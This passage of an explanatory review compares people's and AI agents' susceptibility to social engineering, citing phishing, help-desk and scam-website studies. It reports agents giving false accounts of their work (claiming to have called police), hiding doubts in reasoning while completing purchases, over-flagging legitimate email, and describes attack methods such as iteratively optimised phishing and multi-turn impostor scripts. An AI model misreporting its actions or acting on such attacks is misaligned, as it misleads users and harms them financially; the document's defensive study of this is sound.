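| Arizona State, payroll message with caller's name, possibly tricked | 31 of 300 | 10% | 7–14% |

The drop at the IRS in 2004 and the rise in 2007 are both too large to be chance, if we treat the samples as random. The difference between 2001 and 2007 could easily be chance. The effect of the warning in the office-key experiment is also fairly well supported. The Twente phone experiment provides the weakest evidence, because its three groups could all have the same true rate: 35% is within all three intervals.

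The intervals account only for chance. For the IRS audits, they are valid only if the auditors' judgement in picking employees was as good as random selection, and they don't cover differences between a bank in 2026 and a Dutch university or a tax agency twenty years ago. The IRS audits also predate the general use of two-factor authentication, so the same mistake might now give an attacker less. I'd put more weight on the range across most of these live tests, in which roughly a third to two thirds of people complied, than on any single rate.

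### Impostors who call the help desk

Controlled tests of help desks are much harder to find. This may be partly because a company's help desk can have only a handful of clerks, and a researcher who gets a real employee's login reset locks that employee out of their account. Companies hire professionals to test their help desks but rarely publish the results.

Stephanie Carruthers, the IBM tester, told Kosinski that her team calls clients' help desks, impersonates an employee and tries to get a password reset. "To date, we have been successful every single time we've done that," she said. She didn't say how many attempts that covered. Ten successes in ten attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 72%.

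Carruthers is also counting campaigns, and a campaign may include several calls. If each clerk had only a 30% chance of giving in and the testers could call ten times, they would get at least one reset in 97% of campaigns. Her clients may also be unusual, because some companies probably order such a test when they already suspect a weakness. IBM sells these tests, so a perfect record is good advertising. The claim is still informative, because a single help desk that refused every call would have ended the perfect record. It shows that skilled callers can usually get at least one clerk to comply, but not how often a typical clerk does.

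Results from hacking contests have similar limits. Carruthers helps run one at the DEF CON conference, in which 14 teams phone real targets. In the contest she described, every team met at least some of its objectives. These included getting people to reveal information as well as to do something risky, so a team could score without obtaining anything like a password.

Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, describes such calls in more detail. The court documents, as described in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, begin with a call on August 11, 2023, in which the caller asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a login service. The clerk asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network, but the caller had no password for that either, so the clerk reset both. The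 caller then said the second proof of identity wasn't working, and the clerk reset that too.

In two more calls the same day, the caller persuaded the help desk to reset the second proof of identity and the Okta password again. The help desk also agreed to change the phone number that received the employee's login codes. The attacker used this account to explore the network, chose an employee in IT security, and made two further calls to get that person's login protections reset. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing.

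Clorox alleges that the help desk granted at least eight requests without checking the caller's identity. This doesn't amount to a compliance rate of 100%, because the lawsuit covers only an attack that succeeded and the caller may have reached the same clerk more than once. Cognizant blames the damage on what it calls Clorox's "inept" internal security.

The lawsuit describes what the clerks should have done. From January 2023, Clorox wanted them to use a tool called MyID to verify callers and let them reset their own passwords. If the tool was unavailable, the clerk was supposed to ask for the employee's username and manager's name. After a reset, the help desk was supposed to email both the employee and the manager. The emails might have exposed the attack quickly, but a prepared attacker could probably have found out a manager's name. Carruthers says her team talked someone at a client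 company into revealing a code word that changed regularly. She recommends combining several checks, such as a code sent to a phone the employee registered earlier.

Clorox was not the only target. Mandiant, a security consultancy, describes a criminal group, active since at least early 2022, that calls help desks, poses as employees and asks for new passwords and changes to login protections. In the first half of 2025, other attackers compromised dozens of organisations by calling employees directly and persuading them to approve a malicious version of a business application. *'Vishing' Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat*, from the N.C. Department of Information Technology, reports that Mandiant also found voice phishing overtook email phishing in 2025 as a way into organisations. These findings show that enough calls succeed to make the method worthwhile, but they don't give a success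 rate because they don't include the number of calls that failed.

### Why conversations succeed more often than emails

The Twente experiments offer the closest comparison between email, phone and personal visits, because Bullee ran all three at the same university. When he emailed 593 employees asking for personal information, 19.3% of those who got a generic email complied, as did 28.9% of those who got one with a personalised opening. On the phone, 40% of unwarned employees installed the software, and in person about 59% handed over their keys.

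The denominators explain part of this pattern. The phone experiment included only people who answered, and a visitor can ask for a key only if someone is there. The email rates also include people who never opened the message. If only half of the recipients read the generic email, 19.3% of recipients would be about 39% of readers, almost the same as the phone rate. The requests also differed. Some people might hand a key to a visitor but refuse to type personal details into an email, or the reverse.

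Unanswered calls also help explain why Verizon's median rate for simulated attacks by phone and text message was only 2%. As the Arizona State test shows, a company that calls every employee once and counts unanswered calls as resisted will get a low rate even if many of the people who answer are fooled. The rate among people who answer is more relevant for a comparison with an AI assistant, which answers every message.

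Even so, conversation itself probably makes people more likely to comply. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, argue that people on the phone feel they must respond at once, while an email can wait. A caller can also change the listener's mood before making the request. Kosinski adds that other people can do little to intervene once the victim has answered, whereas a company can filter an email or delete it from other inboxes. Ordinary politeness probably matters too. Some of the IRS employees said they were willing to help in any way once they heard that IT was calling, and the Twente script made the caller sound like someone doing the employee a favour.

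Harris and colleagues tested live scam calls on 186 university participants, mostly students. The participants had consented and knew a scam call would come within three months, yet the calls still deceived a large fraction of them. The callers had to follow a script, and a call counted as a failure if the participant's questions forced the caller to depart from it significantly. A real attacker would have answered the questions. The Twente callers also used a fixed script, so both experiments may understate what a skilled caller could achieve.

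Some callers also have the advantage of familiarity. Tu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 50 employees got calls from women they worked with, who tried to obtain their online banking usernames and passwords. The callers succeeded with 32% of the employees (95% interval 21–46%). Employees have good reason to trust a colleague they know, so this rate is better evidence of the risk from insiders than from strangers.

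Until recently, an attacker who wanted these higher rates needed a person to make each call. A recorded message could reach thousands of phones but couldn't answer questions. That trade-off is weakening. In a separate DEF CON contest, Carruthers and a partner narrowly beat a chatbot with a synthetic voice at live phone scams. The chatbot changed its voice and tactics from call to call and persuaded some people to visit websites it chose.

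## Being deceived and being talked into wrongdoing

An employee who clicks on a fake policy notice and a manager who abuses a colleague on a caller's orders both count as successes for the attacker. A success rate therefore combines three different failures. Some people do something that would be fine if the attacker's story were true. Others break a rule they know, to be helpful or because someone in authority tells them to. A few do something they can see is harmful.

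We can usually tell these cases apart by asking whether the action would still have been wrong if the story had been true. If not, the person's only mistake was to believe the story. If the action would still have broken a rule the person knew, or visibly hurt someone, the deception is only part of the explanation.

### The policy notice and the identity check

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of simulated phishing at 20 companies owned by one European group. One email asked employees to sign a policy review, and 7.2% of recipients did something unsafe, such as clicking the link. If the notice had been genuine, signing it would have been part of their job. An employee who takes company policy seriously may even be more likely to click than one who ignores it. The 7.2% figure measures how many people missed a fake, and is very weak evidence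 about their honesty or sense of duty.

Suppose a help-desk clerk skips the identity check out of sympathy for a caller who claims to be locked out an hour before a deadline, with a furious boss waiting. If the story is true, the reset harms nobody, but the clerk has still broken the rule. The rule exists because clerks can't tell true stories from false ones over the phone, so a clerk who applies it only to suspicious callers has more or less abandoned it. The risk falls on the account owner, who isn't on the line. The clerk means well, but account owners can't rely on such a clerk. The same is true of the tax agency employees who admitted after the audit that they had known not to share a password.

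This assumes the clerk knows the rule. If the employer never taught it and the clerk believes the caller, the clerk has made the same kind of mistake as the employee with the policy notice.

### The nurses and the unknown doctor

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues published a test of whether nurses would follow a dangerous order given over the phone. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith, from the psychiatry department, phoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before they reached the patient.

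Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug. Even if Dr Smith had been a real doctor, giving it would have broken hospital rules, which didn't allow medication on a telephone order. The drug was also missing from the ward's stock list, and the dose was double the maximum. So this figure mainly measures rule-breaking. The nurses said in interviews that doctors often gave orders by phone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused, so on these wards an order that broke the rule probably no longer made nurses suspicious.

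The experiment is much weaker evidence that nurses will knowingly harm a patient. About half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The others said they had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses gave these explanations after learning what they had nearly done, so they may have been making excuses. But if they were telling the truth, none of them went ahead believing the dose was dangerous.

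In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses, and only two prepared to give the overdose. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they could consult colleagues. The 95% intervals, calculated as for the phone tests, are 78–99% for the first experiment and 3–33% for the second, so chance can't explain the difference.

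The nurses in 1977 probably refused because they knew what too much Valium does, or because a colleague told them, rather than because they had spotted an impostor. The caller used a familiar doctor's name, which should have made the call more convincing. The experiment changed all three conditions at once, so it can't show which one mattered, but it suggests that nurses who believe a caller can still refuse an order when they understand the harm.

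Medical staff can also follow a wrong order from a real doctor. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues in which a senior doctor, who was in on the study, gave a wrong drug order to 48 teams practising the resuscitation of a child. Exactly half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the doctor behaved more hierarchically and when team members were poor at challenging each other.

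### The caller who posed as a policeman

Between 1994 and 2004, a man posing as a police officer phoned McDonald's and other fast-food restaurants and persuaded staff to strip-search people. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's alone, according to a Kentucky appeal judgment, *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (Acree, 2009).

On April 9, 2004, the caller told Donna Summers, an assistant manager in Mt. Washington, Kentucky, that one of her employees had stolen a purse or wallet. On his instructions, Summers made an eighteen-year-old employee undress and took away her clothes and phone. The ordeal lasted more than three hours, and the employee kept objecting and asking to leave. The caller also had Summers fetch her fiancé, who sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions while Summers was mostly out of the room. Summers learned of the assault only later.

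Summers believed she was helping the police, and McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with them. That might excuse her for calling the employee into the office, but not for the rest, because even a real policeman's instructions over the phone wouldn't have made it acceptable to keep a frightened, undressed teenager there for hours. The teenager's distress was obvious, and the managers felt some sympathy for her but still refused to let her go.

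Other people in the restaurant reacted differently. A cook, Jason Bradley, talked to the caller for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and left. The judgment doesn't suggest that he had recognised the fraud, but he didn't need to, because what was happening was wrong whoever was on the phone. He refused to take part, but he went back to work without getting help. Much later, a maintenance employee and several colleagues recognised the call as a fraud, and it ended.

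The courts divided the blame. The fiancé went to prison, and Summers pleaded to a misdemeanour without admitting guilt. In the civil case, McDonald's lawyers blamed the managers' poor judgment, according to ABA Journal's *$6.1 M Award in McDonald's Strip Search*. But the jury found the managers not negligent and awarded both the employee and Summers damages from the company. McDonald's legal department had known about the calls for years, and Acree held that the evidence supported a finding that management had deliberately chosen not to warn restaurants.

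These calls don't give a success rate, since nobody knows how many managers hung up. Stanley Milgram's laboratory experiments come closer to giving a rate for visible harm. Volunteers gave what they thought were increasingly strong electric shocks to a person who answered questions wrongly. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a recent similar experiment, 36 of 40 people in one condition pressed every switch, though the scale stopped at 150 volts (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*).

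Even here, a false belief may partly explain why volunteers obeyed, because they could assume that a university wouldn't let anyone come to serious harm. Some also thought they were serving a good cause. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, when people who had obeyed orders to give shocks explained why, "for science" reasons came up 31 out of 70 times.

### Whether good conduct depends on the situation

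Some philosophers, known as situationists, conclude from experiments like Milgram's that ordinary decency depends heavily on circumstances. We normally expect a person with a trait such as honesty or compassion to show it in many settings, including difficult ones. If most people had such traits, experiments should show them behaving consistently, and situationists say people don't behave that way.

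Doris's *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) opens with an experiment at public phone booths. Of the 16 callers who found a coin that the researchers had left in the phone, 14 then helped a passer-by who dropped some papers, compared with one of the 25 who found no coin. Doris concludes that behaviour varies more with the situation than with the person, and that people usually have only narrow, "local" traits, such as being helpful after a small stroke of luck. Gilbert Harman went further in a 1999 paper, writing in the abstract (as given on PhilArchive) that there is "no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense".

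The phone-booth study is weak evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), it was tiny and later researchers had trouble replicating it, though many other studies have found that mood affects helping. The article also describes an experiment in which 70% of people who were alone went to help a woman who seemed to be hurt in the next room, compared with 7% of those sitting beside a stranger who did nothing.

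Obedience fell from 95% to 11% between the two experiments on nurses, but this isn't a good example for the situationists, whose argument depends on trivial changes having large effects. Whether a nurse knows the drug is an important difference, and a careful nurse ought to behave differently in the two cases.

A common reply is that the experimenters judged people by the situation as it really was, rather than as those people saw it. Gopal Sreenivasan makes this criticism in *Errors about errors* (2002), though he accepts the experimental data. The criticism applies very well to the fake policy notice, because a deceived person's values can be intact. The employee who clicks may be as conscientious as ever, having believed there was simply a policy to sign.

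Doris partly answers this by suggesting that whether people notice what matters may depend on the situation. In a study of people in a hurry, some who failed to help apparently didn't notice that anyone needed it. Doris reads Milgram's results in two ways. The volunteers may have known they should stop but given in to the experimenter's pressure, or the pressure may have kept them from seeing that compassion should come first. Hofling's nurses fit both readings, since some missed the overdose and others noticed it but deferred to the doctor.

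Intact values are a good defence against blame, but they are less reassuring to a patient. A nurse who stops reading labels whenever a doctor sounds rushed is unsafe, however much that nurse cares. The reply also does little to excuse Summers, who could see the employee's distress. Bradley's refusal suggests that the outcome depends on the person as well as the situation, although their situations differed because he walked in on a scene that Summers had been drawn into step by step.

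Defenders of virtue ethics also point out that Plato and Aristotle thought virtue was rare, so it is unsurprising that most people fail these tests. That may save the theory, but it doesn't help a company that has to staff a help desk with ordinary people. Doris's advice is more useful here. He says people should avoid situations likely to overwhelm their good intentions, rather than rely on their character once they are in them. For a help desk, that could mean software that won't issue a password until the caller has passed the check, even if the clerk feels sorry for them.

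### When the attacker relies on good traits

Tóth and colleagues also tested which emotions make phishing emails work. In 2024, they sent more than 13,000 emails, based on 31 templates, to about 1,300 employees. They labelled each template by whether it appealed to fear, curiosity, greed or altruism, and whether it sounded urgent or authoritative. Altruism, which here includes ordinary cooperation with colleagues, had the strongest link with unsafe actions. Urgency and authority had no detectable effect.

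Recipients fell for the six altruistic templates nearly twice as often as for the other 25 (about 7.8% versus 4.2%, if we weight the templates by the number of groups that received them). The correlation for altruism was only 0.07, but such correlations stay low because few people fall for any given email.

Most of the successful "altruistic" emails looked like routine work. An HR request to update personal information fooled 10.8% of recipients, and a follow-up about a quick approval fooled 10.6%. A notice that someone had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a tool for tracking software tasks, fooled 36%, but it went to only two of the 30 groups. An email headed "Can you assist me with this?" fooled just 0.8%. There is better evidence that promptness and cooperation make employees vulnerable than that kindness does, though with so few templates, other features of the emails could explain the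 difference.

The result for authority doesn't conflict with the experiments on nurses or the police calls. The researchers were testing whether official-looking emails work better, which is very different from testing whether people obey a direct order from a doctor or policeman who is waiting on the line. They labelled 23 of the 31 templates authoritative, including a Zoom webinar invitation and a DHL delivery notice.

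Richard Dubniczky, one of the researchers, noticed similar patterns between departments, though some departments were too small for firm conclusions. In Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025), he says HR, finance and legal staff were more likely to open dangerous attachments, perhaps because they handle attachments all day. He adds that this doesn't necessarily reflect a worse attitude to security. Developers tended to click on the Jira notice.

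If attackers succeed by exploiting cooperativeness, a low click rate on a phishing test isn't a sign of good character. A team that answers colleagues quickly could easily do worse than one that ignores its email. A company can give its staff a safe way to help instead of making them less helpful. For example, when a caller claims to be an employee, a clerk can call back on that employee's registered number, and so help genuine callers without relying on their word.

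### Which rates bear on moral reliability

| Test | Result | If the story had been true | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake policy notice | 7.2% acted unsafely | Signing was part of the job | Spotting a fake |
| Hofling's nurses | 21 of 22 obeyed | The order still broke hospital rules | Keeping rules, and reading a label |
| Nurses in 1977 | 2 of 18 obeyed | The dose was still too high | Refusing a harm they understood |
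| Resuscitation teams | 24 of 48 obeyed | The order was still wrong | Challenging a superior's mistake |
| Milgram's volunteers | 43.6% of 740 went to the maximum | The shocks still hurt someone | Refusing visible harm |
| Police calls to McDonald's | Over 30 successes, failures unknown | The search was still abuse | Refusing visible harm, but not as a rate |

Nearly all the click rates from simulated phishing belong in the same category as the policy notice. The recorded payroll calls at Arizona State and the Twente calls about a computer sending spam belong there too, because most people who complied were doing what a real payroll office or IT department might reasonably ask. The tax agency's password calls measure whether people follow a rule. The Twente office key case is harder to classify, because it isn't clear that staff knew of any rule against lending their keys.

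A company that wants to know whether clerks follow the rules could test them without deception. It could have employees who really are locked out call the help desk without the details they need to pass the identity check. A clerk who resets the password anyway fails the test despite believing nothing false.

The same distinctions apply to AI assistants, whose attack success rates usually combine all three failures. Suppose an agent forwards a file because a planted email convincingly claims that its user approved this. Forwarding the file would have been fine if the user had approved, so the agent failed only to spot a fake. A support assistant that is told to verify callers but resets a password without doing so has broken a rule, even if the caller owns the account. An agent that mentions a warning sign and pays anyway is harder to excuse as merely deceived, though it may not have concluded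 that the payment was fraudulent. Testers can investigate such cases more directly than they can with people, by rerunning the same agent with one thing changed. If the agent stops complying once the tester spells out the harm, it had probably missed the harm the first time. If it still complies, better detection of fakes won't fix the problem.

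## How often AI assistants fall for deceptive messages and websites

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that six AI agents from six companies caught every phishing email in a sample from old public collections and obeyed none of them. When the researchers adapted phishing emails to each agent, one agent caught none and complied with most of them, while another still caught them all. How often agents fall for phishing depends heavily on the deception, as it does for employees, and on which model is running.

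### Emails adapted to the agent

In this test, the agent works as an inbox assistant that sees an email's sender, subject, text and links, and chooses how to handle it. The detection rate is the share of phishing emails that the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from. The compliance rate is the share for which it clicks the link, provides the information or drafts an unsafe reply. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can miss a phishing email and still send a harmless reply. GPT-5.4 missed 6 of the 11 emails adapted to it but complied with only one.

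The old emails were an easy test, since most of the collections date from the 2000s and the models probably saw many of the emails in training. For the harder test, one language model wrote phishing emails from a set of instructions, and another repeatedly revised those instructions, keeping a change only if the target agent then did worse. The researchers excluded unrealistic emails, hidden commands and fake system messages, so the harder test covers phishing, not prompt injection.

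Qwen3.7-Plus detected none of the 12 emails adapted to it and complied with ten. Kimi K2.5 complied with seven of 12, and Grok 4.20 with three. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 detected every email adapted to them. Sonnet 5 also complied with none of the emails adapted to the other five agents, for a total of zero out of about 70. That result is still compatible with a true compliance rate of up to 5%.

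Tan and colleagues then wrote one general set of instructions based on the patterns that had worked, and tested the resulting emails on nine more agents. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The batch contained only 11 phishing emails, so each of these four agents detected at most one, and the least compliant of them complied with five. The 95% interval for five out of 11 runs from 21% to 72%.

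The nine agents also received emails written from the instructions adapted to each of the original six. Adding up the published results for all seven batches gives steadier figures, based on 82 phishing and 58 legitimate emails per agent.

| Agent | Detected | Complied | Legitimate emails reported as phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 0% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99% | 0% | 17% |
| Grok 4.6 | 99% | 0% | 41% |
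| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 30% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 9% | 49% | 0% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 7% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen-Max | 6% | 79% | 0% |

The three agents that never complied also raised many false alarms. Grok 4.6 reported two fifths of the legitimate emails as phishing. A language model wrote those emails too, so they may have looked odder than real office mail. But an assistant that reported close to that share of a real inbox would be very annoying to use.

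The detection rate doesn't reveal this problem because archiving counts as a success. In one batch, Claude Opus 4.8 reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from all 20 emails, including the nine legitimate ones. That may have been right for some of the legitimate emails, since not every email needs an answer. But an agent that archived its whole inbox would also have a detection rate of 100%. The compliance rate is more informative if it is reported with a count of false alarms.

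### Requests that look like work in progress

Agents were worst at spotting requests that posed as a continuation of existing work. In one example, a supposed colleague thanks the recipient for an update on a shared project, then asks for an access token to finish setting it up. Agents were better at spotting emails that openly claimed authority or demanded a quick answer. Across 180 emails, each tactic correlated only weakly with missed detection (0.24 for continuing work, −0.15 for authority and −0.20 for urgency).

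Tan and colleagues got better evidence by changing the emails. GPT-5.4 detected 25% of the originals, 58% once the researchers removed the references to existing work, and 100% when they replaced those references with appeals to authority and urgency. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 67%, 92% and 100%. Each figure is again based on about a dozen emails, but both agents detected a larger share after each change.

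This is probably because security advice constantly warns about urgent demands from the boss, and language models have been trained on a lot of that advice. A request that fits into ordinary work lacks that warning sign, and the most successful emails in the year-long test at 20 European companies also looked like routine work. The agents in *AgentPhishing* also could not check whether the shared project existed, because they saw one email at a time and had no mailbox to search.

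A small trial suggests that a mailbox doesn't help if the agent never uses it to check requests. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis gave an email agent a mailbox full of invented business documents and ran it with two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. An outsider posing as the team lead asked for login details during a supposed technical emergency, and the agent found them in the mailbox and sent them to an external Gmail address. It also sent a customer list to someone who claimed to be working from home. It did both even under strict instructions to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

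The same agent was good at spotting technical tricks. It investigated a malicious app that asked for access to a Google account, judged it suspicious and stopped. Varonis sells data security, and four staged attacks on one agent are too few to estimate a rate. But as in *AgentPhishing*, the agent was better at recognising suspicious technology than at doubting a plausible colleague.

### Scam websites in the middle of a task

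Web agents that shop or book travel can run into scams without anyone sending them a message. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment platforms and rental listings. It ran each of six models once on each of 377 ordinary tasks on these sites, such as booking a rental. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying or entering a password, even if it had voiced doubts. It counted as detecting the scam if it stopped before that step and warned the user.

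The sites deceived GPT-5.6 Luna in 11% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 18% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%. The rates for the other three models were also in this range. Across all six models, agents fell for the scam in 22% of runs and stopped and reported it in 75%. In the remaining 3% they did neither, for example because they reached the action limit.

Agents complied far more often when a scam site asked for a payment (28% of runs) than when it asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet (2%). A test that used only password requests would have suggested that the same agents almost never fall for scams.

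Agents may fall for real scams more often than these figures suggest. Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a telltale sign, such as a fee to withdraw a prize, before the final step. About half of the original sites already showed at least part of such a sign, and the researchers added one to the rest. A real scam shop may show no such sign until the victim has paid.

The password-manager company 1Password tested eight models on a mixture of emails and websites. Its test, called SCAM, put each model through 30 workplace scenarios three times, with simulated email, a browser and a password vault (Meller, 2026, *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*). Safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores give credit for warning the user, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of attacks succeeded.

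The company also counted 287 critical failures in 720 scenario runs, such as leaking a password or sending money to a criminal. Not all of them involved deception. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to forward a coworker some meeting notes that contained database passwords, and every model forwarded them every time. This is a serious mistake but not social engineering, so SCAM's totals somewhat overstate how often agents fall for tricks.

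### Conversations with an impostor

The attacks described so far each use a single email or website, while a caller can keep adjusting the story. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents in long conversations with an impostor played by GPT-5.4. The agents had access to simulated payment apps, contacts and passwords. The impostor might pose as a relative, start with a small request and work up to larger ones. An attack succeeded if the agent sent money without authorisation or gave away sensitive information.

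In the 160 Chinese-language tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model. In the English tasks, which He and colleagues ran on ten of the 11 models, they ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more often in English (43.1%) than in Chinese (18.1%), while attacks on Gemini 3.1 succeeded less often in English (38.8%) than in Chinese (52.5%). He and colleagues conclude that resistance depends on language and culture. That may be right, but they designed the two sets of tasks separately, so the stories differed as well as the language.

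The quality of the script mattered here as much as the choice of lure does in phishing. People wrote the tasks with help from fraud specialists, spending about an hour on each. Their scripts worked against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with at most 31.3% for scripts that language models wrote alone. A test that relies on automatically written scams can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

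On average, the agents verified only about 15% of the claims that needed checking, although in half the tasks they could have contacted a family member who would have denied the story. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no way to check. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice falsely confirmed the story to agents that did check.

Some agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. He and colleagues counted 54 such claims for GPT-6 and 195 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Chinese tasks. They argue that much of Opus's apparent safety comes from these claims. The count alone can't establish that, because Opus might have kept the money safe without them. But the false claims can do harm even when the scam fails, because a user who reads that the police are coming may well do nothing more.

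A website can also win an agent's trust over several steps. In *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), sites that gave coding agents genuine help before asking for something harmful succeeded in 71.4% of simulated workplace tasks. A site succeeded in a task if at least one of up to two attempts worked.

The closest test to the attack on Meta's support assistant is part of *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), which covers many kinds of attack on 14 models. Three of its tasks involve a support agent that can issue refunds and change the email address on an account. In one, an important customer urgently wants a refund without an identity check. In another, someone claims that a manager has authorised a change of email address. The third is a control, in which a genuine customer passes the identity check.

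The agents failed these tasks in 4.0% of runs without a live user and in 16.9% when a simulated user talked to them. If none of the failures with a simulated user involved the genuine customer, the failure rate for the two deceptions was about 25%. Adding a user also changes other things, such as the length of the exchange, so social pressure may explain only part of the increase. The agents failed partly because they didn't follow the rules, like a clerk who skips the identity check, and not only because they were gullible.

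Across all its tasks, which include planted instructions and misleading tools, the attack success rate rose from 26.9% to 41.1% when a live user took part. The rate changed by ten percentage points or less for most models, but GPT-5's rose from 25.7% to 64.7%. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran the GPT-5 models on the lowest reasoning setting, so that result may be a poor guide to how they behave on higher settings.

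### Whether newer models do better

None of these tests includes the strongest models on sale in December 2026, and the newest models tested had mixed results. Models seem to be improving quickly at resisting single emails. GPT-5.4 detected 5 of the 11 emails adapted to it, while GPT-5.6 detected all 12 emails it received from the same set of instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 complied with none of the 82 phishing emails in the table above.

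Models have improved much less in long conversations. The impostor succeeded against GPT-6 in 27 of the 160 Chinese tasks and against GPT-5.4 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *ScamWorld*, published the same month, also tested recent models, and even the best of them fell for about one scam site in nine. Many of the models it tested were small, cheap versions, so stronger ones might do better. But a company that wants an assistant to read thousands of emails a day may well choose a cheap model, so the results for cheap models are still relevant.

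### Recognising a scam and going ahead anyway

Agents are much better at identifying scams when asked to. Wu and colleagues sent the same models back to the same sites and asked them to look around and say whether each site was legitimate or a scam. The agents identified 97% of the scam sites, whereas in the middle of a task they had stopped and reported the scam in 75% of runs. They also identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. Meller says in Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* that every leading model can identify a phishing page when asked.

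The 97% shows that the models can recognize a scam when asked, but it doesn't show that the agents knew the sites were fraudulent when they paid. The question raises the possibility of a scam and makes looking for one the whole task. An agent that is shopping has to think of that possibility by itself while working on the purchase.

The text the agents wrote as they worked is better evidence. They fell for the scam in 492 runs, and in 220 of those (45%) they named a specific risk before taking the final step. So in about 10% of all runs an agent noticed a risk and went ahead anyway, and in another 12% it went ahead without mentioning any specific risk. Failure to notice the danger, or at least to mention it, therefore accounts for roughly half of the deceptions.

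In the other half, the agents treated the risk as an ordinary condition of the deal. One questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said wouldn't count towards the rent, and then paid it. Another noted that it had to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, and paid. On the terms it described, that payment was a bad deal even if the site was honest, so deception doesn't fully explain the agent's mistake.

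Wu and colleagues found that agents expressed some concern in 354 of the deceived runs, and in 317 of these they justified going ahead by citing the user's request. Some took a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often reasoned that the user had never agreed to the site's terms. These are only the agents' own explanations, but they suggest that many failures occur because an agent, though suspicious, believes the user has already approved the action.

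Sometimes an assistant recognizes a scam too late. In one SCAM scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 opened a link to a shared document, found a login page, took the user's real password from the vault and submitted it. It then correctly explained that the address was fake, so it knew enough to avoid the trap but examined the address only after submitting the password. Agents that fell for a scam in *ScamWorld* were also hasty, typically taking only two actions between first seeing the telltale sign and completing the final step. Only 13 of the 492 opened a page such as the site's terms or reviews.

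Agents are more likely to act on their doubts when a site asks for secrets. After voicing a concern, agents in *ScamWorld* still made 23% of the requested payments but met under 1% of requests for passwords, card details or wallet access. Training has probably taught them that passwords are secret, while paying is a normal part of shopping. Other models did worse in a test described in AI Brief's *Web agents leak sensitive data even after recognizing scams* (2026), which covered four models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 91 simulated scam sites. Agents that had called a site suspicious still submitted critical personal data in 35.9% of sessions.

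A user may never learn of the agent's doubts. In 220 of the deceived runs, the agent raised a specific concern near the end, but in 164 of those it did so only in its reasoning and not in its messages. A person or program reading only the messages would have seen the agent complete a purchase without mentioning the concern.

### What a warning costs

Since the models can already identify most scams, a reminder to check for them might be enough. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to each task telling the agent that sites could be fraudulent and that it should check them before paying or giving out information. Across the three models tested, detection rose by 25 percentage points and deception fell by 24, to about 1%. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible lowered deception by only one point, so they probably weren't being deceived just because they treated the payments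 as simulated.

The reminder also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed on legitimate websites by 3 percentage points. Whether that is worth it depends on how common scams are. If an agent carries out 10,000 tasks and one site in 1,000 is a scam, the reminder would prevent two or three deceptions but stop the agent from completing about 300 legitimate tasks. If one site in ten is a scam, it would prevent about 240 deceptions and stop the agent from completing about 270 legitimate tasks.

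The 3 points are a rough estimate, because they amount to about five tasks out of 159. Each lost task may also matter little, since an agent that stops to ask the user a question counts as failing, and answering a question is much less trouble than recovering a stolen deposit. But if a cheap purchase from a well-known shop requires answering many such questions, the user might as well shop without the agent.

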